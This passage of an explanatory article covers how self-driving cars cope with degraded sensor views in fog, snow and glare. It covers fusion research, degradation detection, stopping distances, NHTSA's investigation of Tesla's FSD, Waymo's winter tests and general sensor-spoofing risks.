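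For distant cars in snow, the new network and its best competitor tied at 56.2. Palladin and colleagues attribute the small gains for cars to the labels, because the test excluded cars with fewer than five lidar points. If snow or fog removes a car's lidar points, the test leaves that car out, even though another sensor might still detect it.

Cameras can also be the sensor that fails. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, started with detectors that use lidar and *4D radar*, which measures height as well as distance, direction and speed, and added a camera to them. They tested on K-Radar, a driving dataset that includes fog, sleet and heavy snow. Snow or rain on the lens often obscures only part of the picture, so their method estimates how reliable each region of the image is:

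1. People sort the recordings by whether the camera's view is clear, partly obscured or fully obscured.
2. A network compares camera features with lidar and radar features from the same places. It learns to rate them as similar when the view is clear and as dissimilar when it is fully obscured.
3. These similarity ratings become training labels for a small second network, which learns to predict a reliability R between 0 and 1 from the camera features alone.
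4. In use, the detector multiplies each camera feature by 0.2 + 0.8·R, so a completely unreliable region keeps a fifth of its strength.

The table gives results for L4DR, the better of the two detectors they extended. The scores are average precision for locating cars on an overhead map of the road.

| Camera's view | Lidar and radar | Camera added without weighting | Camera added with reliability weighting |
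|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 77.0 | 80.2 | 80.4 |
| Partly obscured | 78.4 | 78.1 | 82.1 |
| Fully obscured | 59.0 | 55.6 | 59.0 |

Without weighting, a fully obscured camera lowered the score by 3.4 points. With weighting, the camera no longer lowered the score, but it couldn't raise it either. Weighting helped most when images were only partly obscured, because some regions were still usable. In heavy snow, it raised the score from 53.8 to 60.4. On a stricter measure that includes the cars' height, the score in heavy snow rose only from 37.0 to 37.8.

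When Park and colleagues let the detector learn the weights from its detection errors alone, without the separate reliability labels, its overall score fell from 78.6 to 76.4. The full method scored 82.0. It estimates reliability only for the camera, so the detector has no such safeguard against a failing lidar or radar.

### Recognising that the view is poor

*Degradation detection* means recognizing when a system's own sensors no longer provide a clear enough view. It can't rely only on the main network's output, because a network that detects no cars in fog gives the same output as it would for an empty road. A separate check has to look for things that should be visible, such as lane edges and some contrast near the horizon, which a camera should usually detect, or the road surface, which should return echoes to a lidar. If several of these signals disappear at once, poor visibility is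 a more likely explanation than an empty scene.

The check also needs a threshold. Suppose visibility is poor in 100 of 10,000 minutes of driving, and the detector recognises 95 of them but raises a false alarm in 2% of the clear minutes. It gives 95 correct warnings and 198 false ones, so about two thirds of its warnings are wrong, and drivers may learn to ignore them. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the detector would miss more minutes of poor visibility.

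The car has to recognise the problem early enough to do something about it. If it travels at speed v, detects obstacles at distance d, brakes with deceleration a and takes a time T to start braking, it can stop before an obstacle only if

v·T + v²/(2a) ≤ d

If a car brakes at 5 metres per second squared on a wet road and detects obstacles at 50 metres in fog, it can safely drive at up to 72 km/h when its software starts braking after half a second. The limit falls to 58 km/h for an attentive driver who needs 1.5 seconds, and to 31 km/h for an inattentive driver who needs 5 seconds to understand a warning and brake. A car that wants a driver to take over in fog should therefore slow down before it hands over.

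During the drive, washers and wipers can remove dirt, and heaters can melt ice. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle can't clear. It excludes ordinary rain if the wipers can deal with it, and darkness if the headlights can. Cleaning can also help locate the problem. If the view improves afterwards, the problem was on the lens, and if it doesn't, the cause may be in the air.

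A system's *operating limits* are the conditions it is approved for, such as roads without snow and visibility above 200 metres. These limits keep a car out of weather it can't handle only if a person or a system checks the weather. Bijelic and colleagues found that extreme weather was local and changed very quickly. A forecast for a whole city can therefore miss a bank of fog on one road, so the car still needs to recognise the fog when it gets there.

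If no driver is available, the car has to stop by itself. Stopping in a traffic lane in fog risks a collision from behind, while finding a safe place at the roadside requires the view the car has just lost. The car can still use a stored map and what its sensors recorded a few seconds earlier, which is another reason to react early. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with a small number of cars that have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, so an ordinary handover to someone in the car is impossible. That document opened an audit of how Tesla certified the cars under federal safety standards and doesn't concern their performance in fog.

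### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The most detailed public record of a dispute about detecting a degraded view comes from the US road-safety regulator. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to intervene. In mid-2021, Tesla began dropping radar in favour of cameras alone and added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated.

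NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024. It covered about 2.4 million vehicles and four crashes, including one in which a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. At that stage, NHTSA described the possible problem broadly, as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage of investigation, covering about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency now listed nine crashes, with one death and one injury. It had also narrowed the alleged defect to the car's failure to detect a degraded view in time and warn the driver appropriately. Under this description, a camera's inability to see through glare is not in itself the defect.

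NHTSA reports that, in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and NHTSA found that in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA says the data "raise concerns" about the detection system, both as first released and as later updated, but it has not concluded that the vehicles have a safety defect.

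Tesla reported a fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing that update the next day. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is a weaker claim than saying the update would have prevented those three, and it suggests that Tesla expected no effect on the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

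To calculate how often the system fails, NHTSA would need to know not just about the nine crashes but also how far the cars had driven with FSD in fog, dust and glare, and how often the warnings worked. NHTSA also believes that such crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying them uniformly. NHTSA planned to examine six more recent incidents.

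On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla the letter mentioned above, with 24 requests. Several of them concern the steps between a loss of visibility and a crash:

- how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it, the warning and the system switching off;
- how far the cameras can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare;
- how many correct detections, false alarms and misses the detection software produces, and what Tesla gave up when it reduced false alarms;
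- why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed its chime.

NHTSA also asked for all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone doesn't show what the document concludes.

NHTSA also asked whether public statements about FSD match what the system can do. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had written that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and the company had written that the system can drive in whiteout conditions. Drivers who believe such statements have less reason to take over when fog appears. According to NHTSA, the reported circumstances indicate that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions were impairing FSD or that they were responsible for intervening.

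Tesla's answer was due on 12 August 2026. A timeline that Digital Trends published in October lists the March upgrade as the latest step in the visibility case and mentions no answer or recall. It also omits the July letter, so it may be incomplete.

Digital Trends also describes a weakness in how Tesla monitors the driver. The main monitor is a cabin camera that follows the driver's face and eyes, but according to the owner's manual, this monitoring won't activate if sunglasses hide the eyes or the light is poor. Drivers wear sunglasses when the sun is low, which is also when glare is most likely to blind the road-facing cameras. This is another case of the redundancy problem, because low sun can disable both safeguards at once.

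### The argument for cameras alone

According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, Tesla's reliance on cameras alone makes FSD essentially blind in glare, fog or dust. But people drive with their eyes, so cameras might be enough in principle, and adding a second sensor that is often wrong can make the combined system worse.

A company that can't combine two sensors well may be better off with one. In dense fog, Bijelic and colleagues found that a camera alone did better than late fusion, and that radar alone detected few cars. Radar scored low partly because the device reported at most 100 targets at a time, but radar also captures little detail. Software that has to choose between a false radar echo and a clear camera image may brake unnecessarily.

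But better fusion solved this problem in the same experiments. The entropy-weighted network beat the camera in dense fog, and Park and colleagues' weighting removed the harm caused by an obscured camera. When snow or rain covered the whole camera image, their lidar and radar still scored 59.0, whereas a car with only that camera would have had no usable image. These research systems ran on recordings, so they don't show how much radar would help Tesla's current software.

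A careful person who can't see in fog usually notices and slows down. Tesla's cameras could support the same behaviour, and a slow car doesn't need to see as far. But FSD would have to detect when its view is degraded, and NHTSA is investigating that part of the system. This weakens the comparison with people as an argument for FSD.

Tesla has also said that a method it calls direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. If the method uses raw sensor readings, it could keep detail that is lost when software turns them into an ordinary picture. It couldn't recover detail where the sun has saturated the pixels, or where thick fog has scattered the light from a distant car. NHTSA has asked for a technical description and test results.

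### Waymo's winter tests

Waymo, a robotaxi company, combines cameras with lidar and radar. Hunt (2026), writing for the news site PhillyVoice, describes footage that the company released on 3 March 2026 of its cars driving through slush and snow in six locations. In Philadelphia, a car drives along a freshly ploughed street with a dusting of snow. The videos from New York City, Denver and Detroit show harder conditions.

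Waymo said its cars could already identify and avoid snowbanks. It was still working on where to pick up and drop off passengers when snow blocks the kerb, on charging in freezing temperatures, and on how each city clears its roads. Its cars had driven autonomously in Philadelphia since December, but with a human driver on board. Hunt notes that the company had announced a move to fully autonomous operation with its newest vehicles but had not said when or in which cities.

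These are the company's own statements and videos it selected. They show that the cars managed certain drives in snow, but not how many drives went wrong or how often the driver had to take over. Better evidence would be an independent count of interventions and collisions per kilometre, broken down by snowfall and by whether the road had been ploughed, together with the hours when Waymo kept its cars off the road.

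Waymo can keep its cars off the road more easily than Tesla can, because a fleet operator can suspend service across a city when a storm arrives, while the owner of a private car decides when and where to drive it. A robotaxi fleet's good results in winter may therefore come as much from operating limits as from better sensors.

### Which of these measures help against an attacker?

A second type of sensor makes some attacks harder. A printed sticker that fools a camera has no particular effect on radar, so an attacker has to deceive both or find a weakness in how the software combines them. But the 0.01% figure in the redundancy example doesn't apply to an attacker who can disable both sensors, because that attacker can choose when they fail. An attacker who can disable only the camera can wait for the 1% of hours when weather has already blinded the other sensor, and may be able to predict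 them from a forecast.

Reliability weighting could help an attacker. A sticker with a bold, detailed pattern has high entropy, so a network that favours high-entropy regions may give it more weight than the road around it. RAF learned to recognise obscured images from snow, rain and fog, so it might treat a sharp image of a misleading sticker as reliable. Neither group tested such attacks, so both risks are unconfirmed.

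Degradation detection can detect an attack that blinds a camera with a bright lamp, because the result resembles natural glare. It would probably miss an attack that changes the image only slightly, because the picture still looks clear. The detector also gives attackers a new target, since anyone who can trigger it at will can make a car slow down or stop in traffic. A more sensitive detector is easier to trigger.

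Operating limits that keep a car from driving in fog reduce the danger from attackers who wait for fog, but not from those who attack on a sunny day. Cleaning the sensors removes mud whether a lorry splashed it or a vandal threw it, but doesn't remove a sticker from a road sign.

Slowing down is the measure whose benefits depend least on what caused an error. At 36 km/h, the car in the earlier example stops in 15 metres if its software reacts after half a second, compared with 50 metres at 72 km/h. The slower car also gets more camera frames before it reaches an obstacle, and hits it with a quarter of the energy if it fails to brake. These benefits are the same whether fog or an attacker hid the obstacle, as long as something prompts the car to slow down.
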